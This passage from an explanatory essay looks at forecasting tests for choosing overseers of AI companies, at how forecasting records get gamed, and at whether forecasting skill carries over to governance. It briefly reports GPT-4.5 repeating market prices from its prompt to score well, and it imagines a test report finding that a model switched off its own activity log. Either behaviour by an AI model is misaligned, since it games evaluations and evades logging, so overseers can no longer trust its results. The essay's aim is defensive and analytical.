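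Some of the tasks involve extending patterns or applying decision rules. Others measure *denominator neglect*, the tendency to prefer a 9 in 100 chance to a 1 in 10 chance because nine is bigger than one. Others involve revising a probability given new evidence. For example, a candidate might be told that 5% of models are unsafe, and that an audit flags 80% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the audit would flag 40 unsafe ones and 95 safe ones, so a flagged model has about a 30% chance of being unsafe. Someone who forgets how rare unsafe models are might say 80%.

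The paper *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that attention to base rates and skill at this sort of updating predict people's forecasting accuracy even after allowing for general intelligence. Both seem useful for an overseer, who will often have to interpret an alarming test result about something that rarely goes wrong.

In the forecasting part, people give five increasing figures for a future quantity to show how likely they think different values are. Setti and colleagues describe 32 questions on subjects including finance, politics, technology and energy. They divide each error by the quantity's past standard deviation. If the price of petrol has had a standard deviation of 40 cents, a forecast that misses by 20 cents has an error of 0.5. This makes errors in cents comparable with errors in percentages, and an examiner doesn't need a crowd forecasting the same question at the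 same time.

The study had 1,194 participants and seven rounds, a week apart. The researchers used answers from the second, fourth and sixth rounds to predict accuracy in the first and seventh. They were therefore using answers to one set of questions to predict accuracy on the same kind of question a few weeks apart. This is a reasonable first check, but predicting who will be accurate about a different subject several years later is harder.

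According to the research paper, one hour of testing explains 75% of the variance in accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of 0.87. An earlier version explained a little over 60%. Its reasoning tasks alone explained about 40%, so the forecasting questions account for the rest of that 60%.

The paper's abstract gives no reason for the later rise to 75%. Better questions or a change in the statistics could have caused it. Any measure of a person's accuracy contains some luck, and researchers sometimes correct for that. If luck made up a fifth of the differences in measured accuracy, the correction would turn 60% into 75% (0.60 / 0.80) with no change to the test. A committee should find out whether the 75% was corrected this way before comparing it with other figures. In Himmelstein's earlier tournament study, the best correlation between past performance and later accuracy was 0.55, which means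 past performance explained only about 30% of the variance.

Like other predictors, the test would explain less of the variance among a shortlist of similar candidates. If the standard deviation of their test scores were half that of the original sample, and everything else stayed the same, a test that explained 75% of the variance in the original sample would explain about 43% on the shortlist.

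The top 20% of people who took the test were about as accurate as superforecasters, so the test seems able to find good forecasters who have never entered a tournament. But two thirds of superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so a committee that used that as its pass mark would reject about a third of the people with the best-established records. An early version of the test was better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones, so a low minimum score may be easier to defend than a ranking of the top candidates.

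The test takes an hour, but the full score takes a month or more because the forecasting questions have to resolve first. Researchers are trying to shorten the wait. Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, developed reasoning tests that predict forecasting skill without any outcomes. An adaptive test chooses each problem based on how the person did on earlier ones, so strong candidates don't waste time on easy problems. Helmer (2024), in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*, had people predict what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. An examiner could score these predictions as soon as those forecasts were in, but the score has the same weakness as others based on a crowd.

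Neither the abstract of *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* nor Setti and colleagues' description of its questions mentions AI risk or a sample of directors, regulators or other senior decision-makers. Some questions are about technology, but a good forecast of a technology company's share price is weak evidence that someone can judge a dangerous model. Senior people may also differ from research volunteers in relevant ways, such as being used to having staff prepare their estimates.

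A regulator or a group of AI companies could fill this gap fairly cheaply by asking serving directors and officials to take the test and then forecast a varied set of AI questions that resolve within a year. With about 85 volunteers, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between test scores and accuracy on the AI questions.

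## How a forecasting record can be gamed

When forecasting scores help decide who gets a seat on a board, candidates have a reason to raise their scores without improving their judgment. The easiest tricks involve only choosing which forecasts to show. Others require access to a market price or an AI system, or influence over the outcome being forecast.

### Choosing what counts

Candidates who pick their own questions can pick ones that are nearly settled. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of AI forecasting systems, takes half its questions from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where the crowd's forecast or the trading price serves as a probability. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that half of these market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If such prices are right on average, a candidate who answered only those questions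 and repeated the price would expect a Brier score below 0.05 (lower is better). Superforecasters scored 0.083 on the benchmark's usual mix of questions.

A committee can spot this trick by using the market price as the baseline, but forecasters can still improve their scores somewhat by choosing which questions to answer. Across 423,396 forecasts, Dominus found that the average entrant did better relative to the market on questions priced near 50% than on nearly settled ones. The difference was 0.035 on the Brier scale, twice the margin by which superforecasters beat the market. Among the strongest 90 entrants, the difference was only 0.013, so weak forecasters have more to gain from picking uncertain questions.

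Quoting an old score can also mislead. The superforecasters' published rating on ForecastBench's market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months of 2026, although they had made no new forecasts since 2024. The rating fell because the benchmark's pool of questions had become harder, which changed the scale. Comparing an April rating with a rival's August rating would have shown a difference unrelated to skill.

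The remedy is to give everybody the same questions and score every question, including those left blank. Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) originally filled gaps on market questions in *ForecastBench* with the crowd's forecast. They accepted that some people would find this too generous, but they didn't want entrants to gain an advantage just by copying forecasts from the market websites. According to Dominus, entrants must now answer 95% of the questions, and a blank counts as a forecast of 50%. The resulting penalty of 0.25 is large on a question with an obvious answer, but a candidate who has no idea loses nothing by leaving a blank. A committee with only a few candidates to test can refuse to score an incomplete set.

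Adding up scores instead of averaging them also discourages people from answering only a few questions. In its spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasting bots, Metaculus ranked entrants by their total score. One bot answered 51 of the 297 questions and finished 41st, although its average would have put it in the top five. Metaculus points out that the bot may just have been lucky on those 51. But totals depend on spare time as well as skill, which is unfair to a candidate with a demanding job.

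Vague wording also lets forecasters choose after the event which probability they gave. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Sherman Kent of the CIA recalled asking colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. They had all approved the phrase, but the odds they had in mind ranged from 20% to 80%. A forecaster who used it could claim to have meant 80% if the invasion came and 20% if it didn't, for a Brier penalty of 0.04 either way. If a grader had fixed the phrase at 50% in advance, the penalty would be 0.25 either way. Any fixed reading is partly a guess, so it is better to count only forecasts that include a number and a date.

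Forecasters can also exploit a question's exact wording. Astral Codex Ten complains about people who profit in prediction markets when a question's resolution criteria differ from what it was obviously meant to ask. A candidate who scores well this way has shown careful reading, which is useful in a director but isn't evidence of an ability to judge risk.

Somebody with several accounts can hide the ones with bad records. Five yes-or-no questions have 32 possible combinations of answers, so a person with 32 accounts can cover them all and guarantee that one has a perfect record. Fewer accounts are often enough to make one look skilled. If 20 accounts make independent forecasts without any skill, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look better than chance at the usual 5% threshold.

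Honest contests with many entrants have the same problem. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's warning that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Dominus therefore corrected for having tested 527 entrants, except for two that other people had singled out beforehand. A committee could ask candidates to declare all their accounts, and could give full weight only to forecasts made after the declaration. It should be suspicious of an account that appears shortly before the vacancy and shows no period of mediocre forecasting.

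### Exaggerating to come first

A proper scoring rule rewards honest forecasts on average, but a candidate competing for one seat wants to come first. Suppose five independent events are each 80% likely. A candidate who honestly forecasts 80% for each has an expected Brier score of 0.16 (lower is better) and can do no better than 0.04, even if all five happen. A candidate who forecasts 100% for each has a worse expected score, 0.20, but a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of scoring zero and beating the honest candidate.

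Exaggerating lowers a forecaster's chance of winning against one honest rival, because the exaggerator loses two times in three. Against 20 rivals who all say 80%, the exaggerator still wins one time in three, which is much better than the chance of about 5% that each forecaster would have if all were honest and a random draw broke the tie. The incentive to exaggerate therefore grows as the shortlist gets longer.

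Asking more questions reduces the chance that a candidate can win by exaggerating their confidence. Under the Brier score, a candidate who always says 100% beats one who always says 80% only if more than 90% of the events happen.

| Independent questions | Chance that always saying 100% beats always saying 80% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 33% |
| 20 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.2% |

These figures would be higher for AI questions that all depend on the pace of progress. The logarithmic score can be gamed too. Its penalty is infinite only when a forecast made with 100% confidence is wrong, so the candidate can say 99% instead and keep the same 33% chance of beating an honest rival on five questions.

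Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed two forecasters who care about both their scores and beating each other. They showed that such forecasters should typically push their reported probabilities towards 0% or 100%. A decision-maker who knows about this incentive can take it into account when using the reports to revise the event's probability, and the paper shows how.

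*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one forecaster believes an event is 80% likely and another believes it is 90% likely. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins if it happens, so by her own estimate her chance of winning rises to 80%.

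People do game forecasting contests in practice. Kaggle, a website that runs data-science contests, holds an annual competition to forecast a US college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that he modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize. Recruiters use Kaggle's rankings to find people to hire, which is close to what a nominating committee would do. The title of superforecaster was also awarded for rank, though exaggerated forecasts alone would not explain why so many people kept it the following year.

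Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner without using chance can always make honest forecasts strictly better for the forecaster than dishonest ones. Such a contest has finitely many possible winners, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to a forecast don't affect who wins. The researchers propose a lottery in which better forecasts have a better chance of winning.

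With two candidates and one question, let R be 1 minus a candidate's Brier penalty. The first candidate's chance of winning is

½ × (1 + R₁ − R₂)

The second candidate gets the rest. In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% would expect a 50.5% chance of winning if she reported 80% and a 49.4% chance if she reported 95%. She therefore does slightly better by being honest.

With several questions, the organiser can hold a separate lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. If there are enough questions, this almost always picks the most accurate forecaster. But it guarantees honesty only if learning the answer to one question would not change anyone's forecast on another, which is often not the case for AI questions.

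The lotteries also add a great deal of luck. The ideal forecaster who says 70% would have only a 52% chance of winning each lottery against the candidate who says 90%, because their Brier scores differ by 0.04 on average. Telling them apart would take 2,500 lotteries, compared with 84 questions scored in the ordinary way. A committee would do better to ask as many independent questions as it can and pass everyone above a set standard, instead of appointing whoever ranks first. Exaggeration shows up in a record as many forecasts near 0% and 100% that turn out wrong more often than those probabilities imply.

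### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

Calibration is even easier to fake than a high rank. Suppose a candidate gave ten events a 90% chance and only seven happened. The candidate can then find 20 events that are practically certain and give them a 90% chance too. Once those occur, 27 of the 30 events will have happened, which is 90%, and the calibration chart will look perfect.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster can become well calibrated without knowing anything about the subject. In their setup, a forecaster states a chance of rain each day and learns each evening whether it rained, while an opponent who knows the forecaster's method chooses the weather to spoil the record. If the forecaster follows a fixed rule, the opponent can ruin the record by making it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise.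 But a forecaster who picks the number partly at random can become as well calibrated as anybody wants over a long enough period, whatever the opponent does.

A simplified version of the argument uses two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose it has rained on 60% of the days when the forecaster said 45%, and on 40% of an equal number of days when the forecaster said 55%. The 45% forecasts have been too low and the 55% forecasts too high. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between them. Rain would make the record for "45%" worse and the record for "55%" better, and a dry day would do the opposite. The opponent has to choose the weather without knowing how the coin will land, so the two effects cancel out on average. The forecaster's total error then grows only about as fast as it would by chance, which is much more slowly than the number of days, so the average error shrinks towards zero.

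The forecaster can always find either a number that is already accurate or two neighboring numbers, the lower one too low and the higher one too high. This is because a forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the errors must change direction somewhere between them.

This method relies on learning each answer before making the next forecast, so nobody could use it on a test that asks for 20 city populations in one sitting. It could work on a public record built over several years, though few people would go to the trouble. The result matters to a committee mainly because it shows that good calibration, however long it lasts, doesn't prove knowledge.

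Other pass-or-fail tests have the same weakness. In *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003), Alvaro Sandroni showed that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is almost sure to pass a test, whatever those probabilities are, then an ignorant forecaster can also be almost sure to pass by randomizing their forecasts in the right way. A committee can avoid this by requiring, say, a Brier score below 0.20, but it would then probably fail even a forecaster who knew the true probabilities if the events were fair coin tosses, for which the best possible expected score is 0.25.

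Comparing forecasters avoids the problem when at least one of them is well informed. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (2008), by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, compares them by which one gave a higher probability to the outcomes as a whole. Suppose two candidates are perfectly calibrated, but one always answers 50%, while the other answers 80% or 20% and is on the right side 16 times in 20. When the probabilities each gave to what happened are multiplied together, the second candidate's total is 47 times the first's.

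In *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008), Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart test whether each forecaster stays calibrated when events are grouped by both forecasters' predictions. Suppose an informed forecaster gives 80% to a group of events, and four in five of them happen. If the other forecaster gave those same events 50%, he is miscalibrated on them. A forecaster who knows the probabilities passes this test whatever the others do, and an impostor tested alongside him will nearly always fail in the long run.

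These proofs assume an ideal expert and a very long record. If nobody on the shortlist knows much, comparing the candidates will at best identify the least ignorant one, so the committee should give the same test to some proven outside forecasters.

### Copying a crowd or a market price

A candidate can get a good Brier score by copying people who know more. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found that GPT-4.5 ranked first among AI models on ForecastBench's market questions partly by repeating the prices in its prompt. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

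In August 2026 Dominus calculated the score an entrant could get on ForecastBench by copying. The benchmark's rating runs from 50 for always forecasting 50% to 100 for perfect foresight. An entrant who submitted the price given in the instructions, which is ten days old by the time forecasts are due, would get about 70.9. The benchmark's own AI models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. The superforecasters scored 4.7 points above the copying score, and the best AI system, from the company Cassi AI, scored 5.7 points above it.

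Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entrants did significantly worse than the price they had seen, and that none clearly beat it after correction for the number of tests. This is slightly too harsh, because the calculation appears to use the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was more accurate than the older price entrants saw. The results are similar when compared directly with the older price, as 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no higher than they would have by copying it.

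The two near-exceptions were Cassi's system and the median superforecaster. Other people had already named both, so Dominus also tested them without the correction, and both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017). The superforecaster result combines 39 people's forecasts on just 57 questions. Showing that a single candidate adds something to the market price would usually take many more questions.

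A committee can't prove that a candidate copied the market just because their forecasts resemble market prices, since a well-informed person will often agree with the market. The superforecasters had also seen the prices, and one of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right", which might be a considered judgment or a way to save time. A better sign of copying is that a candidate's forecasts change only after the market has changed.

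The committee can remove the benefit of copying by subtracting, from each candidate's score, the score that the market price at the time of the forecast would have earned. It can also hide other people's forecasts, as Metaculus did in a contest between bots and professional forecasters. The best option is to write its own questions on topics that have no market, such as unpublished safety tests. Scoring candidates by how close they come to the crowd's forecast would make the problem worse, because a copier would get full marks.

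### Submitting an AI's forecasts

A candidate can now buy a forecast from an AI system instead of copying a market. Astral Codex Ten asked one made by FutureSearch whether the US rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. In five minutes and for $8, the system returned a probability of 7%, an explanation and 212 sources. A rival system's forecast was 8.8%. A human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question, so a committee could not have told from the number alone which of them had produced it.

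Whether such systems match the best people is disputed. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were no longer statistically distinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for those from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. The institute warned that it had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024, and that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

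Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas they normally discuss and revise them. It also argues that many of the market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, resemble the data-heavy questions on which machines have an advantage. Its other objection is that nobody had checked whether the leading systems were copying market prices, though Dominus checked this a month later. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute concedes the point about old data and plans to collect new human forecasts.

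Good Judgment also cites a Financial Times comparison of forecasts for US interest-rate decisions. The AI did as well as the market but relied heavily on market prices, while superforecasters beat both in September 2025 by staying at 100% when the market was in the low 90s. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a forecast of 100% beats one of 92% by only 0.0064 on the Brier scale for a single event that happens, and a forecaster who exaggerates would also have said 100%.

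Metaculus has run contests in which ten professional forecasters and the best bots answer the same new questions. It combines each side's forecasts, and a score below zero means the bots did worse than the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
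| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the latest gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot that summer, down from nine in the spring.

An AI won the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth. In July, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told the Hindustan Times that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. A determined candidate for a well-paid directorship could spend that much too. But the win may overstate the bot's skill, because the cup's human entrants aren't necessarily the world's best and luck matters a lot over one season. A bot from Preseen came third in the spring cup and was around 40th midway through the summer one.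 Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter by a forecaster who works with Preseen, calls such placings "more like exhibition results".

A weak candidate can use a cheap forecasting system to build an impressive record if the system forecasts about as well as a professional, or even slightly worse. A committee therefore doesn't need to settle whether such systems match professionals.

### What an unsupervised record can still show

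The date of a forecasting record now matters because a candidate could have got the forecasts from an AI. In ForecastBench's first round, in 2024, superforecasters clearly beat every AI model, and Metaculus's professional forecasters were still well ahead of the bots in mid-2025. A candidate who was beating strong human forecasters before mid-2025 probably didn't get the answers from an AI. The same record built in 2026 is much weaker evidence of the person's own forecasting skill, although it shows that they can keep up a tedious task and recognise a good forecast.

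It may be reasonable to let candidates use AI, since directors will have it at work. Telling the Future reports that the top human forecasters already use it to find information and supplement their own analysis. To measure what each person adds, the committee could give everyone the same AI forecasts and score them on how much they improve them, as Dominus compares entrants with the market price. But even if the AI always gave 80% when the true chance was 70%, and a candidate corrected every forecast, the committee would need 336 questions, the same number as before, to detect the improvement.

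Some questions are harder to outsource to AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional forecasts when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts still thought they were worse at these than top superforecasters. AI forecasters have also underestimated AI progress, as human superforecasters have. Overseers have to make both kinds of forecast, though these weaknesses may not last.

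A supervised test gives more direct evidence about the person. The candidates sit in a room without phones or AI and answer questions the committee has kept secret. ForecastBench describes a plan to guard against the opposite problem, people secretly doing the work of machines, by giving AI teams 1,000 questions and only 24 hours to answer them. Human candidates need time to think, so the committee must ask fewer questions, and luck then has more effect on the scores. The test also measures how people forecast without the tools and colleagues they would have on a board.

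Asking for written reasons helps less than it used to. Karger and colleagues had superforecasters submit their reasoning, search terms and useful web addresses, but an AI can now supply all of these. Interview questions are harder to prepare for. A committee could pick a forecast from the candidate's record and ask what evidence would have led the candidate to double it, or change one fact and ask for a new number on the spot. A candidate who gave a 10% chance of a serious security breach should be able to say how much of that came from past breaches and how much from this company's defences. Somebody who copied the number may struggle to answer. But a fluent talker can invent a plausible story, so the interview should only supplement the score.

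### Forecasting what one controls

A company director can have an accurate record because they know or influence the answers. One question in Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament was whether OpenAI would file the first formal document for a stock-market listing before 15 March. An OpenAI director might have known the plan or voted on it, while outsiders had to guess from the news.

Using inside knowledge is legitimate, and a board would want its members to do it, but it makes comparisons with outsiders unfair. If a candidate's advantage disappears on questions about other companies, that is a sign it came from inside knowledge. A committee can leave out questions about the candidate's own employer when comparing the candidate with outsiders, and compare insiders on those questions only with colleagues who had the same information. Insiders can still be wrong, as were the researchers who badly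 misjudged whether their own clinical trials would finish on time.

Influence over an outcome is more dangerous than information about it, because it gives a forecaster a reason to change what happens. Suppose a director has publicly given a 95% chance that the company will disclose fewer than three security incidents this year, and it has already disclosed two. If a third occurs, the director's Brier penalty will be 0.0025 if it stays secret and 0.90 if the company discloses it. Most directors would not hide an incident to protect a score, but a scoring system for overseers should not reward hiding one. Astral Codex Ten mentions gamblers who go further and threaten journalists to keep them from publishing information that would lose a bet, though it says such cases are rare.

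An overseer can also get a worse score for a warning that prevents an accident. Suppose a director warns that there is a 30% chance of a serious accident if the company releases a model, and persuades the board to fix the fault first. No accident follows. Scoring the forecasts against that outcome would give the director a penalty of 0.09 and a complacent colleague who had said 2% a penalty of 0.0004. The grader should void both forecasts, because they were about a release without the fix, which never took place.

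Whoever grades the forecasts can also have an interest in the result. OpenAI set a goal of building an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and that month it announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had succeeded. It defined the intern as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of the system's successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed human intervention.

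OpenAI's definition allows for human direction, so its claim may well be fair. But a grader who expected an intern to finish most such tasks without help would have decided the other way. Someone who had given the goal an 80% chance would get a penalty of 0.04 under OpenAI's definition and 0.64 under the stricter one, and an OpenAI director would belong to the organisation that chose the more favourable definition. A committee using such a question should decide, before anyone forecasts, how much human help is allowed, and have someone outside the company measure how much was given.

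## Whether forecasting skill carries over to governance decisions

A record that passes these checks shows that a candidate can estimate the chance of an event. An overseer needs such estimates to act, but also has work to do before and after making them. Suppose a company's directors are about to discuss releasing a new model, and page 40 of a test report includes the finding that the model switched off its own activity log.

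| Step | What a director has to do | Does a forecasting score measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the question | Read page 40 and see that the board should discuss it | No, because the examiner supplies the questions |
| Estimate the chance | Put a probability on a serious accident after release | Yes, as far as the scored questions resemble this one |
| Estimate the effect of an action | Judge how much a three-month delay would lower that probability | Only if the scored questions ask about effects |
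| Weigh harms and benefits | Decide how much risk is worth accepting, and for whom | No |
| Act against pressure | Vote for a delay that the chief executive opposes | No |

A director with an excellent forecasting record might not read far enough into a long report to find a warning. A committee could test for this by giving each candidate a thick file of incident reports, with a few real warnings buried in it, and asking what they would raise with the company.

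There is some evidence that good forecasters also reason well about what information to seek and how to interpret it. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment*, gave two sets of reasoning problems to superforecasters, less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments, and undergraduates. About 340 people took each set. One problem asked whether a doctor should order a scan that could not change the treatment. The right answer was no, and 71% of the superforecasters gave it, compared with 63% of the other forecasters (a difference that could be due to chance) and 38% of the undergraduates. A board makes the same mistake if it pays for another audit when it would delay the model whatever the audit found.

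In another problem, participants estimated the chance that an engine part flagged by a screening device was really cracked, which takes the same kind of updating as the earlier example of an audit that flags unsafe models. Among superforecasters, 46% got this right, against 19% of the other forecasters and 6% of the undergraduates. Overall scores on the problems correlated with being a superforecaster at 0.46 in one set and 0.60 in the other. But the other forecasters had worked alone and had no training in probability, which may explain part of the difference. The problems also supplied all the numbers, and nobody had to make a decision with real consequences.

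### A better forecast and a worse decision

Suppose delaying a model would cost $1 billion and certainly prevent an accident that would do $100 billion of harm. If the chance of the accident without a delay is p, delaying prevents p × $100 billion of harm on average, which exceeds the cost whenever p is above 1%.

The true risk is 1.5%. One director estimates it at 0.9% and votes to release the model. Another estimates it at 3% and votes to delay. The first director is closer to the truth. Her expected Brier penalty is only 0.000036 above that of a forecaster who says 1.5%, compared with 0.000225 for the second director, and she also has the better expected logarithmic score. But releasing the model costs $1.5 billion on average and delaying it costs $1 billion, so her decision has the higher expected cost, by $0.5 billion, even though she is the better forecaster.

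This happens because the scores depend on how far a forecast is from the truth, while the decision depends only on which side of 1% it falls. It doesn't follow that a board should prefer pessimists. If the optimist always gives 60% of the true risk and the pessimist always doubles it, their mistakes look like this:

| True risk | Optimist | Pessimist | Expected cost of the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
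| 0.4% | 0.24%, release | 0.8%, release | None |
| 0.8% | 0.48%, release | 1.6%, delay | $0.2 billion, by the pessimist |
| 1.2% | 0.72%, release | 2.4%, delay | $0.2 billion, by the optimist |
| 1.5% | 0.9%, release | 3%, delay | $0.5 billion, by the optimist |
| 2% | 1.2%, delay | 4%, delay | None |

The risks the board faces determine which director does more harm. When the true risk is far from the threshold, neither director's error does any harm.

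The optimist's 0.9% is still a serious warning, since it implies $900 million of expected harm. It would justify a $500 million safeguard that worked as well as the delay. But *Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) warns that a forecast of low risk can lead people to act as though there were no risk.

### Evidence from finance chiefs

The nearest evidence on whether calibration affects decisions in organisations comes from company finance chiefs. Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013), in *Managerial Miscalibration*, surveyed senior US financial executives every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked for a range with an 80% chance of containing the next year's return on the S&P 500 share index, and collected more than 13,300 answers.

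Executives' ranges contained the actual return 36% of the time. They were 14.5 percentage points wide on average, whereas the middle 80% of past returns spanned about 42 points. Executives widened their ranges when markets were turbulent, but not nearly enough. In the more volatile half of the quarters, the ranges contained the actual return only 24% of the time.

In one survey, 331 executives gave ranges for stock market returns and for the returns on their own companies' investments. Those who gave unusually narrow ranges for the stock market tended to do the same for their own projects. This is mildly encouraging for a committee that has to test candidates on one subject to learn about another. But the researchers couldn't observe how the projects turned out, so they know only that the ranges were narrow compared with how much company returns usually vary.

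They then matched executives to their companies' accounts, treating narrow ranges as overconfidence. The table shows the difference in company policy associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in overconfidence.

| Overconfidence measured on | Annual investment (average 8.7% of assets) | Debt (average 22.5% of assets) |
|---|---|---|
| One-year market forecasts | +0.2 points, not significant | +1.3 points |
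| Ten-year market forecasts | +0.6 points | +0.5 points, not significant |

For a company with $10 billion of assets, 0.6 percentage points is $60 million a year on top of a typical $870 million. All four differences are in the same direction, but only two are statistically significant, and those two come from different forecasts.

These are correlations, so to get closer to the cause, Ben-David and colleagues compared investment in the two years before and after a new finance chief arrived. Investment rose by 0.7 points more for each standard deviation of overconfidence on the ten-year forecasts. There was no such link for the one-year forecasts, and debt didn't clearly change on either measure. The researchers say they cannot conclude that the relationship is causal. A company that had already decided to spend more might have hired a bold finance chief to do it. The study links calibration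 to different decisions, but it doesn't show that the extra investment was a mistake.

Poor calibration may improve over time. In *The Persistence of Miscalibration*, Boutros, Bendavid and colleagues followed finance chiefs who gave several forecasts over 12 years. They found that the finance chiefs widened their forecast ranges considerably after a miss, but the ranges remained far too narrow overall.

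### Decision-making competence and life outcomes

Psychologists have also tried to measure good decision-making directly. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) gave a varied group of adults seven tasks. These included tests of whether people were overconfident, whether their choices changed when the same options were worded differently, and whether they could write off money they had already spent. The researchers combined the results into a single index and compared it with people's own reports of bad outcomes that poor decisions could have caused, such as bankruptcy.

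People with lower scores reported more of these outcomes, a result also given in the title of a later paper by the same researchers, *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*. These outcomes are more relevant to a committee than a finance chief's spending is, because most people would agree that bankruptcy is bad.

The index also correlated with higher socioeconomic status and cognitive ability. Someone from a wealthy family may get a better education, do better on the tasks and avoid bankruptcy, even if the skill itself didn't protect them. The link between the index and life outcomes remained when the researchers controlled for such differences, but they could control only for what they had measured. Participants also reported their own outcomes, and people who make careless decisions may also fill in questionnaires carelessly. Overconfidence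 was only one of the seven tasks, so even a causal link between the index and life outcomes wouldn't show that calibration was responsible.

An experiment could test whether better calibration leads to better governance decisions by giving calibration training to a random half of a group of directors and comparing the two halves' later decisions. The closest evidence so far is that targeted teaching has improved high-school students' decision-making competence. This shows that people can learn the skill, but not that learning it changes what happens to them.

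### Who can predict what an action will do

To choose between a delay, an audit and a new safeguard, a director has to estimate how much each would reduce the risk. People who recommend policies often avoid giving such estimates. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) note that participants in national security debates often recommend a policy without stating its chance of success, so there is no forecast to score.

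Economists have started to test this skill by asking people to predict the results of experiments. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts and non-experts to forecast how 15 incentives would change the amount of work people did on a tedious task. Academic rank, citations, field and experience with similar settings did not correlate with accuracy. Effort, confidence and demonstrated ability predicted it better.

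The experts as a group predicted the results better than the non-experts did, but were no better at ranking the incentives. Ranking options correctly isn't always enough for an overseer. Suppose three safeguards cost $1 billion each and would cut the risk of the $100 billion accident by 0.5, 1.5 and 3 percentage points. A candidate who predicts cuts of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 points has ranked them perfectly but would buy none of them, although the second and third are worth the money.

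The experts' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. A board may therefore get more accurate estimates by pooling its members' forecasts than by relying on whichever member seems to be the best forecaster.

In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026) found a clearer advantage for experts. They asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 other German adults to predict the results of an experiment on public support for school spending. Among people who received no information about current spending, 77% wanted it to increase. The professors had predicted 65% on average and the other adults 47%. The professors were also better at predicting how support would change when people could learn how much the government already spends.

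Specialising in the economics of education made little difference to the professors' accuracy. Grewenig and colleagues attribute the professors' lead to general forecasting skill and structured reasoning. More than half of the other adults said they had relied on intuition. Some of them were told that 78% of people had supported more spending in a similar survey in 2019, and still predicted only 53% on average.

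Both studies support choosing people who reason carefully over people with the most relevant titles. Neither tested whether people who do well on ordinary forecasting questions also predict the effects of policies well, which a committee would be assuming if it chose overseers by their forecasting records. Their experiments also measured ordinary people's short-term reactions, whereas an overseer has to predict how companies, governments and unfamiliar AI systems will respond to a new rule.

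### Conditional and causal forecasts

As the mask mandate example showed, a conditional forecast mixes the effects of an action with the conditions that prompt it. A *causal forecast* gives the probability of an event if somebody takes the action and everything else stays the same. An action can appear to make an event more likely in one kind of forecast and less likely in the other.

In a hypothetical example, a board tends to delay models that worry it, and a delay halves the accident risk of any model.

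| Type of model | Share of all models | How often the board delays it | Accident risk if released on time | Accident risk if delayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrying | 20% | 80% | 10% | 5% |
| Ordinary | 80% | 10% | 1% | 0.5% |

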